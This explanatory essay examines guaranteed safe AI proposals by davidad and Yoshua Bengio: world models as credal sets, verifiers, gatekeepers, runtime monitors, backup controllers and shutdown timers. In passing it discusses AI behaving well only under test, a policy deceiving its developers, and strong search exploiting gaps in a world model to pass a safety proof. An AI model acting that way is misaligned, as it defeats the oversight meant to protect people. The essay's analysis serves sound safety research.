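# AI safety plans that require actions to be safe whatever the state of the world: the proposals of davidad and Yoshua Bengio, and whether they can work

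## What does it mean to require that an action be safe whatever the state of the world?

Some AI safety proposals would let an AI system act only if someone can show that the action is safe under every description of the world that might be true, not just the most likely one. Two versions have drawn most of the attention. David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", began with a design he called the open agency architecture. It grew into a family of designs called guaranteed safe AI, and into Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, began with a guardrail, a component that blocks an action when its estimated risk exceeds a limit. He developed that idea into a design he calls the Scientist AI.

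The two lines of work are closely related, and Bengio is a co-author of the main paper on guaranteed safe AI. In both, a separate check determines whether an action is safe, rather than the AI that proposes it. The check works out the action's effects in a world model and compares them with a statement of which effects are acceptable. A world model is a formal description of how the world responds to the AI's actions, and it may contain one account of the world or many. Despite the requirement's wording, both davidad and Bengio ask for safety across a set of modelled worlds rather than in every conceivable world, and most of the dispute about these plans is about that set.

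### What testing leaves open

Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour by running a model on many inputs and hiring red teams, people whose job is to provoke failures. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) grant that this finds real faults, but they argue that when it finds none, the reason may be only that nobody tried the input that triggers the fault. They note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. They also cite work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

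A clean test record can support an estimate of the failure rate, under some assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues allow that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing, and a tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is lower needs roughly three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, in which case the record would come from conditions that no longer exist.

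An advanced AI that can tell a test from real use could deliberately behave well only in the test, and powerful AI is likely to create situations without precedent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) add in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that nobody can test every pair of question and answer. Both groups therefore want an argument that puts an upper limit on the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The precedent is encouraging, but bridge engineers had a workable theory of loads and materials, and it is disputed whether anything comparable exists for the surroundings of a general-purpose AI.

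### One action under three theories

A theory here is one complete candidate description of how the world works, and it gives a probability of harm for each action. We need to keep more than one theory because data often fail to single one out. Bengio notes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even an infinite supply of passive observations can fit several causal models equally well. Suppose two alarms in a building always ring together. The first may set off the second, or the second may set off the first. Records of past alarms fit both theories, but the theories disagree about whether the second alarm will still ring if somebody disconnects the first. An ordinary training method tends to settle on one theory that fits and ignore the rest, and Bengio fears that the resulting system will be confidently wrong about something that matters.

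Take an AI that proposes a new additive for a city's water supply. Three theories fit the data. On the first, which has probability 0.90, the additive breaks down quickly and the chance of serious harm is 0.001. On the second, with probability 0.09, it lingers a little and the chance is 0.002. On the third, with probability 0.01, it dissolves lead from old pipes and the chance of harm is 0.6. Weighting each chance by the probability of its theory gives the expected harm:

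0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.6 ≈ 0.007

If the limit is 1%, the action passes. A rule that uses the worst case over the three theories blocks the action, because 60% is above the limit.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the choice between these rules with a committee of wise people. Each member holds a different theory, and all the theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their views amounts to a vote, which goes wrong when the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Listening to the most alarmed member never underestimates the chance of harm, because the true chance is at most the highest that any member gives. Real theories are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues then adjust for how well each one fits the data.

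Averaging can still be right. If the three probabilities are correct, the chance of harm is 0.7%, given everything anyone knows, and an operator who made a thousand such decisions should expect about seven of them to end badly. The case for more caution has to rest on the harm being of a kind nobody recovers from, or on doubt about the probabilities. That doubt matters a good deal in the water example, because the lead theory accounts for about 85% of the expected harm, and the verdict changes once its probability rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Few people would claim to estimate the probability of an unfamiliar theory that precisely.

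### When the probabilities are themselves in doubt

Economists call uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, when no single probability can adequately represent it. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that someone who declines to name a number may have clearly judged that, on the evidence, any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". We usually represent this kind of uncertainty with a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, because a single distribution would imply more knowledge than we have. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set contains its boundary, so that a worst member exists.

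Now suppose that the city's chemists can say only that the lead theory has a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.05, with the remainder split 10 to 1 between the other two theories. The credal set is then a line of distributions, one for each value in that range. The original distribution (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) lies on it. At one end, where the lead theory has no weight, expected harm is about 0.001. At the other end it is

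0.95 × (10/11 × 0.001 + 1/11 × 0.002) + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.031

This is the worst-case expectation, the expected value under the least favourable distribution in the set. It is three times the limit, so the action fails. It is still only about a twentieth of 0.6, because the rule uses the least favourable weights for the theories but does not treat the lead theory as certain. Credal sets are attractive for a safety check because they combine averaging over theories with pessimism about their weights.

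Expected harm changes at a constant rate along the line, so it is highest at one of the ends, and only the ends need checking. Larger problems have more extreme cases to check. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives the example of a small robot. Each move involves two unknown biases, which gives four extreme cases after one move and sixteen after two. The paper's method can search for the worst expected score by following the slope of that score across the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that learn from experience, and attaches an offset to each probability distribution.

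The rule is older than its use in AI safety. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, studied people who value an act f by

J(f) = min over P in C of E<sub>P</sub>[u(f)]

where C is a closed, convex set of distributions and u measures how good each outcome is. Such a person works out the expected utility of an act under every distribution in C, keeps the lowest figure, and picks the act whose lowest figure is highest. Hence the name maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences take this form exactly when they meet five conditions. Three are routine requirements of order, continuity and monotonicity. Another, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone indifferent between two acts should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. The last, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two acts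 with the same sure outcome should not reverse the preference between them.

If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue can explain both choices, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the opposite. The maxmin rule explains both, because it picks the bet whose lowest possible chance of winning is highest. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that some experiments find the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and that some economists attribute it to a habit of suspecting whoever offers the bet.

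The theorem gives some support to the form of the rule in the AI proposals, but it does not determine what C should contain. The chemists could not use it to decide whether the upper end for the lead theory should be 0.05 or 0.01, and the additive passes if it is 0.01.

The economists' rule also ranks acts against each other, whereas a safety check compares one act with a limit. For example, the city might have an alternative additive whose chance of harm is 2% on every theory. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes two standards for preferring one act to another. The stricter standard requires the act to do at least as well under every distribution in the set. Neither additive meets it, because the first one's expected harm ranges from 0.1% to 3.1% across the credal set. The maxmin rule requires only that the act's lowest expected utility be at least as high, so the alternative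 ranks higher. A safety check with a 1% limit blocks both additives.

It is also a mistake to judge actions one at a time without considering how they combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each has a worst-case expectation of −10, so a cautious agent who considers each bet separately refuses both, although taking the pair wins 5 for certain. Judging actions separately can also allow too much risk. If a hundred independent actions each just meet a 1% risk limit, their combined risk is about 63%. A guarantee for a whole policy, the rule by which an AI chooses its actions over time, can therefore differ greatly from a series of guarantees for single actions.

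### Five requirements, from strongest to weakest

"Safe whatever the state of the world" can mean several things, and the water example shows how they differ. In each row, "safe" means that the chance of harm stays below 1%.

| Requirement | Figure to compare with the limit | Verdict on the additive |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in every logically possible world | 1, for any action whatever | Fails, as does everything else |
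| Safe in every modelled world | 0.6 | Fails |
| Safe under every plausible theory | 0.6 or 0.002, depending on the cut-off | Fails or passes |
| Safe in worst-case expectation | 0.031 | Fails |
| Safe in plain expectation | 0.007 | Passes |

An action that is safe under all three theories is safe under any weighting of them, and an action that is safe under the worst weighting in a credal set is safe under every other weighting in it. The test that considers only plausible theories, meaning those that keep more than a stated share of probability after the data are taken into account, does not always fit this order of strictness. With a cut-off of 0.5%, the lead theory counts as plausible and the additive fails. With a cut-off of 5%, the lead theory is excluded, the highest remaining chance of harm is 0.002, and the additive passes. It still fails the worst-case expectation test, which is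 supposed to be less strict. The order holds only if the cut-off is low enough to keep every theory to which the credal set gives weight.

No action can meet the requirement in the top row. Logic does not exclude a world in which the additive sets off a catastrophe, nor one in which leaving the water alone does, so even an AI that did nothing would fail. More data would not help. Suppose there are two rival hypotheses and an observer so ignorant that the probability of the first could be anything from 0 to 1. Evidence arrives that is a hundred times likelier if the first hypothesis is true. A starting probability of 0.5 rises to 0.99, but one of 0.0001 rises only to about 0.01, and 0 stays at 0. Since every starting value was allowed, every final value from 0 to 1 is still there. Philosophers call this belief inertia. An observer who instead begins with a range of 0.05 to 0.95 ends, on the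 same evidence, with about 0.84 to 0.9995. To learn anything in this framework, one has to rule out some states of belief before the evidence comes in. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions proposals to change the updating rule so that it discards the extreme starting points, but these need more work.)

Dalrymple and colleagues put safety in "all possible worlds" at the top of a six-level scale for world models. They suggest this standard might suit a component such as a sensor, but say it is unachievable for social phenomena. Some statements about what a program will output for a given input can hold in every world, because they do not refer to anything outside the program. Whether the output hurts someone depends on what happens next, so checking that requires a model of the world.

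They instead ask for different things for different parts of the world. Their formal definition lets a world model return either a single probability distribution over what follows each action or a set of distributions, such as a credal set. For human behaviour, which nobody can predict in detail, they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours without probabilities and requiring the proof to hold for each, as in the second row of the table. Bengio's rule belongs in the third row. He starts from a very wide collection of theories, in principle any that a computer program can express, gives shorter ones more initial weight, and uses data to narrow the collection to a small plausible set. If any plausible theory predicts major harm from an action, the AI must not take it.

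### A guarantee about a model

Every figure in the table except the first depends on which theories the model includes. There could be a fourth theory, which nobody has thought of, in which the additive feeds a dangerous bacterium and the chance of harm is 0.9. Because the model doesn't include this theory, the calculations above would stay the same. A proof that an action is safe "in all modelled worlds" would still be correct, but the action would be dangerous if the fourth theory were true.

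Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and define their guarantee relative to the world model. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand, and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula needs a trustworthy value for ε, which is hard to get for situations nobody has modelled.

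*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a small working example from robotics, a safety filter that relies on a learned world model. The filter estimates the model's prediction errors while the robot runs and computes the worst outcome consistent with those errors. This makes the filter more robust to mistakes in the model, but it reacts to errors as they appear, and the paper claims no formal guarantee.

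Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least puts them where others can inspect them. That is a fair answer to a defence of testing alone, since the clean million miles also rested on an assumption about the roads. But writing down an assumption does not make it true, and it helps only if someone can find the error before the AI acts on it.

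## How do the open agency architecture and guaranteed safe AI try to meet the requirement?

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad proposed an AI powerful enough to end what he called the acute risk period, the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI system, without creating a worse risk itself. He wanted separate parts of the system to learn how the world behaves and what people want from it, to plan, and to act in real time. When a single network is trained to do all of this, people have no description of the world that they can inspect or check a plan against.

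Davidad cited MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, as evidence that the separation need not reduce capability. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. But MuZero's model is not meant for people to read, and davidad also wants people to understand the world model in his plan. He admits that this part is more speculative.

### From a world model to a deployed policy

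People and AI assistants first write a formal model of the world together. The assistants draft parts of it from scientific data, and people review the drafts much as programmers review one another's code. A version-control system records who approved each change and where the reviewers agree to disagree. Some assistants look for sequences of events that the current model allows but that would surprise an expert, since these may point to mistakes. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that davidad proofread, compare the result to a mixture of Google Earth and a couple of video games. The model would simulate the world at several scales. For example, it would apply the laws of chemistry if a robot in it started a chemistry experiment, but otherwise it would generally not need to simulate anything that small.

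Other assistants help people list, in the same formal language, the conditions that the AI must meet. Most are prohibitions, for example against raising anyone's probability of dying, but the list must also include the AI's task. Some assistants again search for problems, this time for outcomes that meet every condition but that people would still hate.

Developers then train a policy inside the world model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. A verified simulator supplies the practice runs by searching for courses of events that are possible under the model and in which the current policy fails.

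The next step is model-checking. A test samples some runs of a system, whereas a model-checker accounts for every state that the modelled system can reach and computes bounds on how often something goes wrong. One technique, branch and bound, divides the possible situations into regions and computes a pessimistic bound on the harm in each. If a region's bound is below the allowed limit, the checker is done with it. Otherwise, it divides the region again. An AI can suggest where to divide. A bad suggestion wastes time, but it cannot make an unsafe region pass, because a verified procedure computes the bounds. Davidad would use very capable AI models in the checker only where their ability affects how long the check takes, not whether the result is correct.

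With a proof of this kind, developers also do not need to know why a policy might misbehave. If the policy would cause harm in the modelled world, the bound will not hold, whether the policy learned the wrong goal in training or is deceiving its developers.

Different groups want different things, so training produces several policies, and a bargaining procedure selects one that nobody could improve for one group without making it worse for another. The groups' representatives compare the selected policy with a forecast of what will happen without it, then decide whether to deploy it. Kolly and Segerie add a round of red-teaming and inspection before that decision.

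The deployed policy works at a high level and delegates small tasks to narrower systems, and both have time limits. A narrow system's reward turns negative if it has not shut down gracefully by its deadline. This shutdown timer is easier to build than a shutdown button that an AI has no reason to resist. Kolly and Segerie suggest a limit of a minute for a narrow system and a week for the high-level policy, but davidad wrote that the founding coalition might set the policy's limit at some number of decades. The difference matters because Kolly and Segerie describe him as optimistic about a list of prohibitions that keeps people safe for a few weeks, and they thought it could be risky to depend on such a list for decades.

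### Why the world model is a credal set

For each state and action, davidad's world model returns a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, rather than a single distribution. Kolly and Segerie explain that many sciences contain competing theories, and that a single distribution would require the modellers to agree on a probability for each. They grant that a credal set helps only with known unknowns, not with possibilities nobody has thought of.

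Davidad once shared the common objection that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, because a model is not the world itself. He came to think that good enough models are possible, but quite likely only if they represent Knightian uncertainty explicitly.

Take an AI that manages a battery on a small electricity grid and proposes to run it down to half. A generator fails in the next hour with probability 0.02, a figure that decades of records support. If it fails, the operators of a neighbouring network may or may not send power, and nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on that. The chance of a blackout is then 0.01 with their help and 0.5 without it. If the generator keeps running, there is no blackout. The overall chance of a blackout therefore lies between

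0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

With a limit of 2%, the action passes. A pure worst-case analysis would block it, because it would also assume that the generator fails, which gives 0.5. An ordinary probability calculation would require somebody to make up a number for the neighbours first.

Davidad's notation for this combination is P<sub>c</sub>Δ. If S is the set of possible states, ΔS contains all probability distributions over S, and P<sub>c</sub>ΔS contains all the credal sets that one can form from those distributions. Leaving aside what the AI observes, the world model has the form

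S × A → P<sub>c</sub>ΔS

so it takes a state and an action and returns a credal set over the next state. The Δ stands for chance, such as the failure of the generator. The P<sub>c</sub> stands for what computer scientists call non-deterministic choice, where several things can happen and none of them has a probability, as with the neighbours.

The notation comes with a rule for chaining steps. Let C be the credal set for the state after one step, and let f(s) be the credal set for what follows if that state is s. The credal set after two steps is

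{ Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s) q<sub>s</sub> : p in C, and q<sub>s</sub> in f(s) for each s }

Each member of the resulting set comes from choosing any distribution p from C and any permitted continuation q<sub>s</sub> for each state, then averaging the continuations using the weights in p. In the grid example, C has a single member, which gives failure a probability of 0.02, and the continuations after a failure have blackout chances from 0.01 to 0.5. The rule gives the range calculated above. The result is again a convex set of distributions, so a third step can be added in the same way. Mathematicians call a structure with such a rule a monad, and davidad regards this one as the standard way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty.

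The order of the steps in a model can change the chance of harm. Suppose somebody calls heads or tails, a fair coin lands, and harm follows if the call is right. If the call comes before the toss, the chance of harm is 1/2 whatever the call. If the caller sees the coin first, the chance can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how they choose their call. A modeller therefore has to decide what each unpredictable person knows when they act. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of the research programme that he went on to direct, lists this dependence on order among the open problems because it makes such models awkward to program.

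### Three hypotheses, and whether a failure would show

Davidad stated the assumptions behind the plan as three hypotheses. One of these, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that it is feasible to train a purely predictive world model, in credal-set form, that captures enough of the critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period. A group of people must also fully understand the model, in the way scientists understand existing science.

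That last condition is demanding but central to the plan. Davidad wants machine-learned knowledge to have large effects on the world only through something people have understood, and he would discard any knowledge that does not meet this condition. He thinks this is feasible for world models but not for policies. In Go, for instance, the rules (the world model) are short, but nobody can fully explain how the best programs play (the policy). He expected the model mostly to consolidate existing science, leaving the superhuman ingenuity to the planning stage. Building it would still be one of the largest scientific projects ever attempted, though Kolly and Segerie report that he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Critics dispute both the cost and whether any such model could be adequate.

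The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable features of a modelled course of events, each with a value of 0 or less, that meets two conditions. The first is that humanity very probably survives if all the features are near 0. The second is that technology within reach of present science can very probably bring them there. Kolly and Segerie give davidad's analogy that someone who knows little about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Davidad hoped to build the features from a formal notion of the boundaries around people and other entities. The ceiling of 0 gives each feature a maximum that an AI can reach. Dalrymple and colleagues later explained that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, because an AI that has done so has no reason to push further.

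The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis holds that it could become feasible to train policies and have a verified checker, sped up by AI, prove high-confidence bounds on their behaviour. The hypothesis also requires this to happen soon enough that a coalition large enough to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it. Davidad adds a Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, which holds that developers can set time limits in training so that even a very capable policy does not lock in the future. He was "pretty confident" of this second claim.

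He thought all three hypotheses were plausible. More boldly, he claimed that if any of them is false, people will discover this before deployment, and the attempt will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

This is convincing for model-checking, because without a proof there is no deployment. It also holds if the world model is too complicated for people to understand, or if no policy can bring the features near 0 within the model. But other hypotheses concern whether the world model is accurate and whether the features imply safety, and these could fail without anyone noticing. A model that omits something important may look complete to the people who wrote it, and the proof can still succeed. The plan's main protection against this is the assistants that look for surprising events and hateful outcomes. They make it more likely that somebody notices an error in time, but, as with red-teaming,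 finding nothing does little to show that there are no errors.

### How the credal set is supposed to expose a harmful policy

A commenter on davidad's post summarized the central hope with an example. An AI has to put two strawberries on a plate. They must be identical down to the cells, though not necessarily the molecules, and the AI must have no other large-scale effect. People build a world model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They interpret it conservatively, as a convex set of models that they hope contains something close to reality. They then look for a policy with a proof that, in every model in the set, it will very probably do the job and nothing else.

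The commenter hopes that for any harmful policy, some model in the convex hull of the interpretations (the interpretations and all mixtures of them) shows the harm. The set also has to keep enough ordinary probability for useful policies to pass. For example, the air in a room could in principle collect in one corner and suffocate everybody. If a model gives this accident an astronomically small probability, the risk is negligible in practice, but if the model represents it as a non-deterministic choice, no policy will ever pass.

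The battery example illustrates the commenter's point. Suppose a second policy empties the battery every evening and relies on imported power. In a model where the neighbours always send power, its chance of a blackout is 0%, which is better than the cautious policy's 0.02%. In a model where they refuse, its chance is 30%, which exceeds the 2% limit. The cautious policy stays within the limit in both models.

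Mixing interpretations does not help to expose the harm, because a policy that is safe under every original interpretation is safe under any weighting of them. The harm has to occur in an interpretation that the modellers allowed for, if only by listing alternatives for separate parts of the world. Twenty parts with two alternatives each combine into about a million models. But if nobody lists the possibility that the neighbours refuse, the policy that empties the battery can still be proved safe.

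The commenter raised two difficulties with the plan. First, finding such a policy may amount to building and aligning an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can. Second, a system capable of finding it will put adversarial pressure on the theorem, because a strong search for policies that pass will also find some that pass because of a gap in the model. The commenter argued that if the idea works, it should be possible to show in a toy example, where it is easy to see that only mild policies satisfy the theorem. The commenter said davidad agreed and had this on his list of things to demonstrate. A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation also wanted minimal prototypes early, but expected them to fail, and found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory in this way. It is reasonable to ask for a toy example first,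 though it would not settle whether the method scales.

### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

By March 2024 davidad considered his post largely outdated. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he had found that his plan had much in common with those of Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. This led to the joint paper on guaranteed safe AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components have to produce: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and it has to reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier checks the AI against the specification and has to deliver a proof, a bound or something comparable. The world model should cover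 every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, it should be an overapproximation, meaning that it deliberately allows more behaviours than can occur, so that what is safe in the model is safe in reality. For example, a traffic model might let other drivers brake at any moment, although real drivers seldom do.

The formal version, in Appendix B of the paper, uses a set A of actions, a set O of observations and a set S of world states:

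- A policy π maps the observations and actions so far to a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state.
- A safety specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V<sub>ψ</sub> takes the same pair and returns a set of numbers between 0 and 1, as its calculation or estimate of ψ(π, m).

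The system is the package ⟨π, m, ψ, V<sub>ψ</sub>⟩, and it qualifies if V<sub>ψ</sub>(π, m) lies within some permissible set. On the grid, ψ could be 1 minus the worst-case chance of a blackout, which is 0.99 for the cautious policy. A verifier that cannot calculate this exactly might return the range from 0.985 to 0.995. If the permissible values are those above 0.98, the policy passes. The verifier may also keep running and improve its answer as it goes. (The paper requires each range to lie inside the later ones, which would let the ranges only grow. That looks like a slip, since they ought to shrink.)

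This definition does not require safety in the worst case. The set of distributions may contain only one, and ψ may be an average, so a system that is safe only in expectation would count as guaranteed safe if someone had verified that average. If the people who write the specification want safety under every distribution in the set, they have to write that requirement into ψ.

The paper's examples differ greatly in difficulty. One is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is an AI that designs climate interventions, which would require a model of the climate and the ecosystems that depend on it.

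### Levels for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
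| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few tractable properties | Test templates filled at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the AI's responses |
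| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same, using the AI's internal states as well |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known rate of coverage in finite time |
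| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The levels do not measure how likely an approach is to work, and the highest levels for world models and specifications are out of reach for most purposes. A system can also combine high and low levels. For example, a developer could prove a level 9 bound relative to a level 1 simulator, but the proof would apply only to the simulator, and nobody would know how well the simulator matched the world.

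The verifier's levels correspond to different kinds of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the AI never violates the specification, whatever its input. Next is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which means the true probability, relative to the world model, is no higher than the bound. The definition also accepts an estimate of such a bound that is only guaranteed to converge on the right value with more computation. That is much weaker, because the estimate may still be far too low when someone has to decide about deployment, and without a known rate of convergence nobody can tell by how much. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They probably accept asymptotic estimates to make room for methods like Bengio's, in which a neural network estimates how probable each theory is and gets closer to the truth with more training.

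A proof at level 9 can be far too long for anyone to read. This does not matter much if the proof comes with a certificate, a mathematical object that proves a property and is much easier to check than to find. For example, discovering that 8,051 is not prime takes some work, but anyone who has the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. People then have to trust only the program that checks the certificate, which can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

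Certificates for physical systems work in a similar way. Suppose a function B is at least 0 in every state of the grid and at least 1 in every blackout state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next, whatever the neighbouring operators do. If B starts at 0.01, the chance that the grid ever reaches a blackout is at most 0.01. An AI may need an enormous search to find B, but the checker only needs to confirm these properties, so nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it found the function. Dalrymple lists several kinds of certificate based on this idea, and wants a single language in which an AI can use any of them.

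### The gatekeeper

In the first Safeguarded AI thesis, Dalrymple aimed at narrower targets than he had in 2022. He wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or planning clinical trials. This required a model of only the relevant part of the world, but he wanted models from different fields to connect. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model.

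He called the safeguard a gatekeeper, a word he used both for an AI that keeps an autonomous system within agreed limits and for the whole process that produces a safe system. The process starts from copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models that developers can build. Some copies, limited to roughly human ability, help people write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. Another copy looks for proofs, and it may be far more capable because a verified program checks whatever it finds. Developers train a further copy to do the job itself in a way that is easy to verify. When the verifier finds a situation in which this copy breaks the specification, developers add that situation to its training.

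Deployment follows only if the checker accepts a proof of the statement

for every C in I, the probability of an unsafe course of events, starting from C, is at most p

where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Chance enters through the probability and Knightian uncertainty through "for every C", so the statement combines the two in the same way as the credal sets of 2022. An ordinary evaluation averages over a finite list of questions instead.

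Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that the AI harms somebody to less than one in 10,000. To test for harm, one fixes all the unknowns in the world model and runs it twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The AI counts as having caused harm if someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second. A blackout that would have happened anyway does not count against the AI, but the AI also gets no credit for preventing one. If it prevents a blackout in one district in 3% of these comparisons and causes one in another district in 1% of them, its probability of harm is 1%.

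Dalrymple also hoped that competing developers would agree to deploy powerful AI only in this way. He modelled their choice as a game between two players, assuming that the chance of an accident is 0.6% on the safe route and 50% otherwise, and that for ten years the safe route earns about 17% of what unrestricted AI would. Each player does better by making the same choice they expect from the other: taking the safe route if the other takes it (0.66 against 0.51, on a scale where the best outcome is 1) and racing if the other races (0.28 against 0.08). Because the 0.6% is assumed, the game cannot show that the safe route is safe. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's second version of the thesis (May 2026), considers timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before and gives priority to the tools.

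### The backup controller and the time limit

A proof before deployment has to cover everything that the AI might do. Dalrymple describes an alternative, the black-box simplex architecture, in which a fast verifier checks each action just before it happens. The main controller can be any AI, while a backup controller only has to bring the system to a safe state. The verifier has to certify that the backup could very likely still do this after the action. If the verifier cannot do so in time, the backup takes over.

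One can prove by induction that this works. At the start, the backup can restore safety. If it can do so at one step, then either the main controller's next action preserves this ability, or the action is blocked and the backup takes over from a state in which it is proven to succeed. The proof does not require anyone to understand the main controller. On the grid, for example, the main controller might try to empty the battery to profit from high prices. The verifier checks whether, with the battery empty, a simple backup that charges the battery and disconnects customers in a planned order could still prevent a general blackout. If it could not, the main controller is not allowed to empty the battery.

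A standard of "very likely" still allows a small risk at every step, and those risks can add up over a long run. The design also needs a safe state to return to. A power grid has one and a car can pull over, but it is hard to see what a backup controller could do about a molecule whose recipe the AI has already published. For outputs like that, safety depends entirely on the check beforehand.

A runtime monitor deals with a different problem, errors in the world model. It compares incoming data with the model, and especially with the claims on which the safety proof depends. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the main controller when the data and the model disagree. Since nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car in the middle of traffic, they too want a trustworthy backup that can take over. The backup would be of little use if its own safety proof relied on the assumption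 that had just failed, so in their self-driving car example they give it a shorter specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The monitor can only help with errors that show up in the data before the harm is done.

They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. This makes the proof easier, because it has to cover fewer steps, and it leaves less time for errors in the world model to matter. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the lower bound on safety rises from 37% for a thousand steps to about 90% for a hundred. But ten consecutive periods of a hundred steps bring the bound back to 37%, unless the developers use the breaks to find out where the model was wrong.

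## How does Bengio's rule of rejecting actions that a plausible theory calls harmful work?

Davidad wants people to write and audit the world model, and he would do most of the proving before deployment. Bengio would have a machine learn many theories from data and check each action against them just before the AI takes it. In February 2024, Bengio argued that the data rule out most theories and leave a set of plausible ones that includes the true theory. If an action would cause major harm, at least one plausible theory therefore predicts that harm. The AI can go ahead if no plausible theory predicts major harm, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

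The rule's safety depends on the true theory being in the set of plausible theories. Finite data can make the true theory look implausible, though Bengio treats its inclusion as a matter of definition because it is the best possible account of the data. For example, a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries, and someone who sees this may well conclude that the coin is biased. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio wrote later that year with Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and others, proves a limit on how often such bad luck can exclude the true theory from the set. Its guarantees still assume that the true theory was among the candidates to begin with, which critics doubt.

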